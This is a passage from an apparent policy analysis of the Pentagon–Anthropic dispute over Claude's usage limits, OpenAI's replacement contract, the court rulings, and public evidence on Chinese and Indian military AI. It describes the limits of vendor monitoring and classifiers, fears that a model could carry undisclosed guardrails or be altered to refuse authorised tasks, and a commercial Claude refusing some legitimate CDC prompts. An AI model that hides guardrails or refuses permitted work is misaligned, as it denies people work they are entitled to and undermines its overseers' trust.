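In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the answer outraged Michael. The two sides later gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown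 with Anthropic* (2026).

Michael told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of their limits. The court described this as an offer to permit exceptions. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Both descriptions could fit the same proposal, because a company may consider it flexible to allow exceptions by telephone, while a commander with ten minutes to stop a missile would take it to mean waiting for someone in San Francisco to answer.

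Amodei also suspected a misunderstanding. In an email to Michael on 15 February, he wrote that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchanges over "legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

### Whether they disagreed about who decides

Better definitions would probably not have settled the department's dispute with Anthropic, because the department mainly objected to a company setting any limits, however clear. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

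The department has a good argument for this position. An armed force has to know before an operation that its tools will work, and it cannot rely on a supplier that may object to a lawful order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, stressed this "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Voters can also remove a president but not the head of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. And if every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember which uses each one prohibited.

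Anthropic's best case begins with what it knew about its product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the department ran its operations. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, but Anthropic says the department did not accept. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its view, it was declining to sell a product for a purpose the product could not serve, as sellers often do.

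The reliability argument justifies a warning more easily than a ban, because the department tests each model itself before using it and could decide that the risk was acceptable. The surveillance argument is stronger, because no test of Claude can show whether Americans would consent to what the law allows. The department also writes many of its own limits, and ASIS International points out that it could change its policies on autonomous weapons. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in the same article, thought that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable if Congress had legislated on both subjects. Legislation would have taken the decision away from both the company and the department.

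Even after the break, some people in the department thought the two sides could agree on the wording. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael read Anthropic's latest draft and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### The wording that other companies accepted

Within hours of his announcement, Hegseth and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they had agreed in principle that OpenAI's models would replace Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI announced limits much like Anthropic's. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

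The contract language OpenAI published is more conditional. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Under the weapons clause, which drew337494 quotes more fully in *Perfectly Transparent*, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

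This clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not "human control", so a determined lawyer could argue that it never triggers the clause. A more natural reading is that the department must follow its own policy on autonomous weapons. But the department can rewrite that policy, which is already due for an update. It could therefore permit uses of the model in weapons that the clause currently forbids, without OpenAI's agreement.

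| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's published clause | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on weapons** | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Only what the law forbids |
| **Who can loosen it** | Anthropic, by agreeing to new terms | Lawmakers or the department | Lawmakers |
| **Munition that picks its own radar under supervision** | Open to argument | Allowed if the department's rules allow it | Allowed if lawful |

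Google and Elon Musk's xAI had also changed their terms by the end of February to allow "any lawful purpose" as the department defined it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Outsiders cannot check how far any of these promises go. Neither OpenAI nor the government was releasing the full contract, and OpenAI did not respond when asked for specific language (The Intercept, 2026).

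The OpenAI agreement is the best evidence that the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. It covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, but the department's own rules set the boundary, and the department accepted it almost at once. The comparison is imperfect because by then Hegseth and Trump were also angry with Anthropic for arguing in public.

### Two courts, two answers

The department used two different laws against Anthropic, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company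 no chance to respond beforehand. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin also noted that the government continued to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports.

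The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to defer to the department. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

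Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, a disagreement over what a contract means can become a security risk. For example, Anthropic might train Claude to refuse what the company considers lethal autonomous warfare. If the department read that phrase more narrowly, it would see sabotage where Anthropic thought it was keeping to the contract.

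On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it. In the meantime the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which Lin found illegal. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

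### What a company can see of its model's use

A limit in a contract is worth more if someone can tell when the customer breaks it, and Anthropic could not. The facts that the California court treated as undisputed include an unusually detailed account of what the company knew about Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users.

Anthropic trained the model and passed it to the department or to a main contractor. The department and the cloud companies then tested it without Anthropic's supervision. Once the model was running, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also could not update the model like ordinary software, because changing it meant training a replacement, which the department would test again. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.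 The court called the limit on lethal autonomous warfare "purely contractual".

So if an officer had asked Claude Gov to choose targets for a drone swarm, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company. A smaller incident of this kind occurred during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive commented on Claude's use to a software company that supported the department. Michael heard about the comment and concluded that Anthropic was questioning whether the use was proper. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, doubted that the job was right, or had some other concern. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still cited the incident as a reason for the designation. A company that can learn about military uses only by asking its partners may therefore be penalized for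 asking.

AI companies can more easily see how ordinary customers use their models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The government later also cited this case against Anthropic, although nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied with the fix.

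The department also had incomplete knowledge of the models. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into them to impose its own view of morality, according to Lawfare. The department could test Claude on thousands of realistic prompts, and Lin noted that it never explained why this would fail to reveal hidden biases. But no set of tests covers every situation, so some doubt would remain. Because the same doubt applies to OpenAI's and Google's models, the department's case against Anthropic was ultimately about trust.

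OpenAI says that it kept more control. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer, and it runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. It says that this will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits. If this works as described, it is a real advantage over Anthropic's position. But a classifier can assess only the request, not the purpose behind it. A request to sort vehicles in a photograph by type looks much the same whether the vehicles need spare parts or are about to be attacked. A model in a data centre could also still select targets for a drone over a radio link.

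Companies have a harder time seeing how armed forces use their models when contractors provide the access. TechRadar reports that the department once had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose Azure service was not subject to OpenAI's own policies. A company can thus have a strict and sincere policy on military use while an armed force uses its model under another company's policy.

This also matters for agreements between states. Suppose the United States promised China that no commercial language model would choose targets, and China asked the companies to confirm it. Anthropic could have described its contract, but it could not have known whether the department was complying with it.

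### When the maker has no contract at all

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Meta released its Llama models this way. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and train it further, and the company does not receive the prompts, any risk scores or the customer's name.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question-answering, which they had described in a paper that June. Several of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. They further trained a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a small model even then, on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They hoped ChatBIT could help process intelligence and support operational decisions.

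Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It also played down the importance of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model when China was investing so heavily in its own. Both statements were reasonable, but Meta had no technical means of enforcing its ban. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper, and Meta would not have known about researchers who did the same work without publishing it.

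A few days later Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. In effect, its ban on military use now applied only to countries it had not approved. That policy is defensible, but a Chinese reader could understandably doubt that the original wording meant what it said.

The PLA needs American models less now that Chinese companies publish strong ones. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's technology to assess battlefield scenarios. DeepSeek also appears in PLA purchasing records. A senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but offered no public proof.

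DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the software. An arms maker could therefore download R1 and put it in a vehicle without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A brochure or research paper that names the model is weak evidence that DeepSeek took part. It is also weak evidence that PLA combat units use the model, because a demonstration vehicle or a university experiment may never reach them.

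## What Washington and Beijing can see of each other's military AI

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing records, which is how outsiders know that DeepSeek appears in them. It has to tell potential suppliers what it wants to buy, and it often announces who won the contract. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used these notices in three studies of China's military AI. The notices show much about what the PLA wants and whom it pays, but very little about how well its AI works.

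### Counting AI contracts

For the first study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They then narrowed them down:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All purchasing records | 66,207 |
| Announcements of equipment contracts awarded | 21,086 |
| Awards with public details | 18,354 |
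| Awards whose names contained one of 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" or "intelligent" | 523 |
| Awards left after removing 180 that had little to do with AI | 343 |

The last step was necessary because the keywords were broad. "Learning", for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning.

The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9% of the public awards. Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles (mostly aircraft), 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and 38 for maintenance and logistics. But Fedasiuk and colleagues found that Chinese defence engineers often use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, and nearly all the vehicle contracts described the product as "intelligent" without explaining what made it so. A drone that a pilot steers by radio could therefore be counted as AI alongside one that finds its own way, which limits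 what outsiders can learn from the contracts.

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or 1.9% of the roughly $86 billion they thought it spent on equipment. The calculation assumes that AI's share of equipment spending is the same as its share of contracts. The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000 and came to about $49 million. The estimate is too high if other equipment contracts are usually larger, and too low if the PLA's most expensive AI projects are secret. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought secrecy mattered more and called their figure a floor, but the public records are not enough to tell whether they were right.

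They also concluded that China and the United States probably spent similar amounts on military AI. For China they used a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, and for the United States they cited estimates of $800 million to $1.3 billion in 2020. But the American figure excludes another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, while the Chinese contracts include such systems. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether these systems count as AI. Including them would bring the American total to $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is probably well above the Chinese one.

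About a quarter of the 66,207 PLA procurement records were classified as confidential or secret. Fedasiuk and colleagues could count the 2,270 secret notices but learn little from them about what the PLA was buying.

### When a company is also a military supplier

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined who sells AI to the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked some of the model's work by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and the study focused on the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

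Of those 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call "nontraditional vendors". They won 764 PLA contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. But the published values of the state-owned companies' contracts totaled $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors.

China's government has encouraged such companies through a strategy called military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*, 军民融合), which aims to integrate the civilian economy with the defence sector. The strategy is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and make arms makers compete with civilian companies. Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods in 1978. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. Officials have used the term less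 often in recent years, though McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same. They could not tell whether the strategy had produced the new suppliers, because China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

Some of these suppliers are hard to classify as either civilian or military. Chengdu JOUAV Automation says it has sold drones to customers in 40 countries, and it won 12 of the PLA's AI contracts. A former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. The PLA has flown the company's TB-001 combat drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues still count Tengden as a nontraditional vendor because the company does not describe itself as state-owned.

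Universities raise the same difficulty. Tsinghua University won seven of the contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. It also houses CISS, which runs the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings. The contracts make it harder for an American official to say whether Tsinghua is a civilian institution, though they are not evidence about CISS itself, which is a policy centre within a large university.

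The United States does something similar without using the term. Its Department of Defense buys from OpenAI, Google and many start-ups. McFaul and colleagues took the phrase "nontraditional vendor" from one of the department's advisory boards. Under Hu, Chinese policymakers studied American practice, among others, while looking for ways to combine military and civilian resources.

American officials who watch only China's state arms groups will miss most of the PLA's suppliers. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 study appeared on American sanctions or export control lists. But treating every Chinese technology company as part of the PLA would make the military programme look much larger than it is. American technology can also reach Chinese military researchers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that they had used models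 from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

The 2025 study contains no classified purchases, and more than a quarter of its notices give no price. Because a set of notices from early 2023 is missing, McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, although they give it as 16%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. These figures suggest that the PLA was buying more AI, but it may also have published more of what it bought.

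### What the PLA has asked for

Requests for proposals often describe what the PLA wants more fully than contract awards, which record what it bought. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used an OpenAI model to help identify and translate the requests, then read a large subset and referred back to the Chinese text. They focused on requests related to command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

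One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once from more than 200 miles away. Others were for software to predict political events from news reports, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and tools to create and detect deepfakes. Many had small budgets and gave suppliers only three to six months, so the projects were probably trials.

Some requests were open about subjects that the Chinese government usually keeps secret, such as space warfare and offensive cyber operations. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying to reach commercial companies that had not worked with it before. Military-civil fusion makes the PLA easier to study in this respect, because the PLA has to tell unfamiliar companies what it needs if it wants them to bid.

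But the requests are weak evidence of what the PLA can do. None in the sample was for a major weapons system, and a request does not show whether anyone built the product, whether it worked or whether the PLA adopted it. The definition of AI was again broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or using an AI system, as well as data collection and some chips.

Even a detailed request can be hard to interpret. One was for AI that could test the strength of several encryption methods, probably including a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA wants to read old Japanese messages, but acknowledge that it could use the same tool to secure its own networks. Other researchers cannot easily check such interpretations, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold the references because they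 are sensitive. Foreign access to some Chinese research databases has also narrowed.

### The Pentagon's cautious assessment

The US government can supplement these public sources with satellites and spies. Congress requires it to report on China's military every year. The latest edition found, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025), gives a restrained assessment of Chinese military AI.

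The report says that Chinese companies are delivering AI to the PLA and advertised many new systems in 2024. At an air show that November, they displayed a model of a fighter jet designed to control escorting drones. But the report describes the AI features on show as either "aspirational" or modest. The unmanned systems generally still needed people to fly them, programme fixed targets in advance or provide other extensive input.

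The Department of Defense indicates how confident it is in some of these judgments. It judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to use more AI in its war games, and that advances in commercial AI will "probably" help the PLA's cyber forces. The report is most exact about chips. It says that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that Huawei used shell companies to obtain roughly two million AI chip components from Taiwan. These figures don't show how much of the computing serves the armed forces.

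The report's executive summary might give a hurried reader a different impression, because it says that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI, and omits the later judgment that the advertised features were modest. Both statements can be true, since a country can make rapid progress from a low base. The report mostly describes 2024, so its account of AI is now about two years old.

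The department says China "obfuscates" its military goals. China has said publicly that by 2027 it will speed up the combined development of "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", but it has not said what the PLA must be able to do by then. It also does not publish the guidelines that set its top-level military strategy, so American analysts have to reconstruct them from the writings of PLA researchers. This is one reason the report often uses the word "probably".

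China does publish a defence budget, which the department says has nearly doubled since 2013. That is growth of about 6% a year, below the 10% after inflation that Wallace associated with an arms race. But Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the budget leaves out several major kinds of spending, and that China last published a detailed breakdown for 2017. Outside estimates can differ greatly from the official figures. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. Without better figures, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether China meets Wallace's condition for an arms race.

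### What Chinese analysts can read

Chinese analysts who study American military AI have far more official text to work with. They can read the directive on autonomous weapons, follow a Senate dispute over the budget of a single drone office, and learn from a court ruling how the Department of Defense tested and ran Claude. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has published a report on how agencies buy AI that lists 13 purchases and includes the department's comments.

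Contract data are also public. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* notes that earlier contracts had shifted from short experiments to multiyear agreements, probably because agencies were moving from trials to regular use. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that the Department of Defense held 1,319 of the government's 1,743 AI contracts. These could be worth up to about $90.7 billion, but that figure is not what the department has spent.

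By comparison, in the 2025 study, the PLA notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years. The ratio of about 170 to 1 between the US and Chinese figures mainly reflects how much each government publishes and how each source counts, rather than how much military AI each country buys.

According to the Department of Defense, PLA researchers study American strategy documents closely, and PLA training includes "blue forces", units that imitate the equipment, organisation, rules and tactics of the US military. An analyst could learn much about American rules and tactics from published manuals, but American trainers have less information to use when they try to imitate the PLA.

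But more information has not made Chinese analysts less worried about American intentions. The department reports that PLA writings show "significant anxiety" about American competition, and that Beijing sees a consensus in both American parties on containing China. Some PLA researchers argue that China's military strategy must respond to what they consider provocations in the 2022 American defence strategy. This is an American account of Chinese thinking and may be wrong in places. If it is right, these researchers had access to American plans and felt threatened by what they read.

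Chinese engineers have also studied specific American programmes. Fedasiuk and colleagues found several lines of Chinese research on jamming LOCUST and Gremlins, two American projects for launching groups of drones. Replicator, a later programme, gave Chinese analysts an even clearer reason to prepare, because the Department of Defense openly presented its cheap drones as a way to counter China. But the analysts could not learn from the announcement whether the drones would arrive on time or work together in a war.

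### How plans can look like achievements

Each side can mistake the other's plans for achievements, as the case of drone swarms shows. In October 2020 the PLA's ground force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets". Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell from the contract how the PLA would use them, though they might have been for air-defence crews to practise on. From this and other contracts, they concluded that some limited uses of swarms appeared to be operational. Four years later, the Department of Defense still described advanced swarming manoeuvres as a claim about what China would be able to do in future. Both judgments can be true, since a limited swarm is easier to build than an advanced one. But an American who read only the earlier study could have thought China was further ahead than it was.

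In the corresponding Chinese case, researchers were working out how to jam LOCUST and Gremlins while both were still experimental US projects. Starting early can be sensible because a defence may take years to develop, but the researchers were preparing for weapons that the United States had not yet put into service and might never have built.

Something similar could now happen with the successor to Replicator. Suppose a Chinese planner reads that the Department of Defense has requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office. The planner may know that Congress might not approve most of it. But preparing for too few American drones would be worse than preparing for too many, so the planner recommends that China buy defences against the full number the request would fund, along with more drones of its own. An American analyst then finds the Chinese purchase notices and cites them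 as a reason to approve the request, although neither country has built the drones yet.

Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, describes a similar cycle in which one side deploys something new and the other, often seeing this as pressure, spends as much or more to catch up. Qi adds that both countries want to use the technology to shift the balance in their own favour as well as to protect what they have. If so, some of each side's fears are accurate, and a better view of the other's plans would confirm them.

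An American analyst could correct for the optimism of purchase notices by reading what Chinese experts say about their own difficulties, the subject of CSET's 2024 study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA has struggled to get the radar data it needs to train some target-recognition systems, partly because it has so little combat experience. Some PLA officers have expressed serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI to help its commanders decide partly because it does not trust their judgment, a weakness an American could miss by seeing requests for such systems as a sign of strength.

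The doubts also need careful reading, because an expert who writes that China is short of data may be describing a real obstacle or asking for a larger research budget.

Lu Chuanying, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the United States concentrates on building ever more capable models, while China puts more effort into spreading AI through its economy. An American analyst who judges the PLA by China's best model could therefore underestimate how widely the PLA uses simpler ones. Probasco and colleagues similarly warn that a lead in the most advanced models does not guarantee that the US military will adopt AI faster than the PLA.

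### Who benefits from openness

The US complaint about Chinese secrecy is understandable. If American planners do not know what China's forces are for, they have to allow for the worst.

A defender of Chinese secrecy can answer that equal openness favours the stronger side. Suppose a northern navy has 1,000 armed drones and a southern navy has 100, hidden in a few harbours. If both publish their drones' locations, the northern navy can destroy the southern force in a surprise attack. The southern navy cannot do the same, because the northern navy has too many drones to hit at once.

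Qi also writes that AI may help the stronger side find and attack the other's nuclear forces. If the weaker side fears that its weapons would not survive, it may feel pressure to use them before it loses them. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA considers itself the weaker side, so its leaders have reason to take this danger seriously. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who also contributed to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that mutual transparency about strategic weapons will be hard to achieve in the near term because the weapons are so sensitive.

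The argument for secrecy is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as locations, radio frequencies and the weaknesses of a recognition program. It is much weaker for general rules. China could disclose which decisions a human must make before a drone fires, and this would not help anyone find the drone. Secrecy can also harm a weaker country, as it harmed the Soviet Union during the missile gap. As China's forces grow, it can rely less on being the weaker side to justify secrecy.

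Openness about military AI also serves American interests. Congress needs budgets and audits to supervise the armed forces, and companies need to know what the government wants to buy. A strong country can also deter others by showing its strength. But the United States withholds some information, including its contract with OpenAI.

Chinese analysts can learn far more about American budgets, rules and political arguments than American analysts can learn about Chinese ones. Neither side can tell from public documents how well the other's AI would perform in combat. Intentions are the hardest to judge, and American openness helps China less with this than one might expect. The Department of Defense reports that Beijing values working-level meetings partly for gauging American intentions, even though it can already read so much American strategy.

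In June 2024 the Department of Defense and the PLA held the first meeting of an official working group on terms and translations, separate from the Track 2 glossaries. But late that year the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and did not take up the top American general's request for a call. The department believes that China grants or withholds such contacts to reward or punish the United States. If so, China sometimes gives up a chance to learn about American intentions in order to express displeasure.

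The department's statements show why published intentions may not reassure a rival. The preface to its 2025 report says the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and will look for ways to make its peaceful intentions clear. It also says the United States will be so strong that "aggression is not even considered". An American reader may see no conflict between these promises, but a Chinese planner may believe only the second, because the budget supports it.

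## What is known of India's military AI, and by whom

India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, and all three countries have nuclear weapons. The Indian armed forces therefore have strong reasons to study their neighbours' AI and hide the details of their own. The government described the start of its programme in some detail, but much of what outsiders know about later developments comes from generals' speeches and press briefings.

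### Institutions and money

In February 2018 the Ministry of Defence appointed a task force on AI. Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, the head of the conglomerate Tata Sons, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). A year later, acting on the task force's advice, the ministry issued *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), an order that created a Defence AI Council to give strategic direction and a Defence AI Project Agency to set standards and oversee projects. The defence minister chairs the council, which includes the heads of the army, navy and air force and is supposed to meet twice a year. Its duties include reviewing the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI.

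The order gave the agency 1 billion rupees a year for five years, about $14 million a year at the time. It also required each service's headquarters to set aside the same amount from its own budget, which would bring the total for the agency and three services to 4 billion rupees a year. The task force had recommended 10 billion, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The five years ended in about 2024, and it is unclear what funding followed.

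PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research organisation, puts the ministry's total budget for 2026–27 at about 7.85 trillion rupees. The amount in the 2019 plan would be 0.05% of that. This percentage is a poor guide to what India now spends on military AI, because the ministry may also pay for AI when it buys drones, radars or communications equipment.

The products are also hard to count. In 2022 the defence minister presented 75 of them, ranging from unmanned robotic systems to speech transcription software (Joshi, *AI in Modern Warfare*, 2026). OpenGov Asia reported 40 completed defence AI projects. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a later student study by Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), reported more than 100 identified projects, many of them operational. Such totals are a poor measure of military strength because they count a transcription program and an armed robot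 equally.

The army has published more about its plans than about its results. In January 2026 its chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, told Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) that the army would observe a "Year of Networking and Data Centricity". The Tribune's *Army Chief announces 2-year plan to boost data-driven ops* reports that the initiative covers 2026 and 2027. Dwivedi wants to combine information from sensors, units and headquarters into one shared picture, and to build large data sets for training Indian AI. *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the army also planned to use AI for drone swarms, combat simulations and summaries of long reports.

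"Networking and data centricity" sounds much like what PLA writers call "informatized" warfare, the stage before "intelligentized" warfare. A Chinese analyst who relied on the slogan could conclude that India was a stage behind. But Dwivedi also wants the data to support a "shorter kill chain". Joshi reports that in February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly strike targets at least 50 km inside enemy territory.

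Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) reports that the AI company Sarvam signed a five-year agreement in October 2026 with the Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the three services. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists the defence ministry's priorities, which include "target acquisition" and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop". Sarvam will use its own language models. Reducing dependence on foreign models was also a reason for a proposed defence AI centre costing 3 billion rupees, according to TelecomLive's *Art of AI war*. The Sarvam agreement is a framework for later projects, so it is better evidence of what the ministry wants than of what the services will receive.

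Outsiders know more about the army's AI work than about that of the other services. Joshi noticed little from the navy or air force at a large AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, but thought they were probably active too. The air force, for example, has ordered 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks.

### India's terms for trustworthy AI and human control

In October 2024 the armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The Scientific Analysis Group developed it, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024) describes ETAI as a risk-based assessment with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

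Several of these words resemble American or Chinese ones. "Safety and security" covers both meanings of the Chinese *anquan*, so an Indian official could translate *anquan* without choosing between them. The Chinese stock phrase also includes reliability. But it ends with *kekong* (controllable), and none of ETAI's five headings mentions control, although the guidelines under them may. The Chinese phrase doesn't include fairness or privacy.

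Transparency is the word most likely to mislead a rival. The American declaration on military AI asks states to make their systems "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", in the passage that Grantland and colleagues quote. At the Delhi summit, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, similarly said that commanders must know what data a system uses and how its makers trained it, so that the "black box" becomes a "glass box", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Both statements describe transparency to the system's owner, so India or the United States could keep such a promise without showing a rival anything.

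Indian officers describe human control in several ways. Shinghal wanted it "not as a slogan, but as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*, and the next month called for "meaningful human control", according to RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026). Another general has spoken of a "human-in-the-loop". IANS says the Sarvam agreement keeps "human oversight" of operational decisions.

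These phrases could lead to different answers about the radar-hunting munition that chooses its own target while an operator watches. The operator can recall it, which is a kind of oversight. But if "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the munition doesn't meet that requirement, and it wouldn't meet the Chinese glossary's definition of meaningful human control either.

Shinghal's own example is closer to the American glossary's test of whether the person made an informed decision. In it, a machine confidently recommends an immediate strike. Instead of simply clicking "confirm", the commander pauses, asks what information the machine lacks, and discovers that the strike would have killed civilians who began to evacuate a few minutes earlier, not enemy troops.

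India may have internal rules comparable to the American directive on autonomous weapons, but Shinghal's speeches suggest that the country had not settled the main questions in public by February 2026. Shinghal said that India still had to define which tasks AI may assist with, which decisions it may recommend, and which decisions humans must always make, and that legal provisions on autonomous weapons "need to be evolved". A foreign government can learn from these speeches what senior Indian officers want, but it would be unwise to treat the speeches as doctrine that binds every unit.

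### What AI did in the fighting of May 2025

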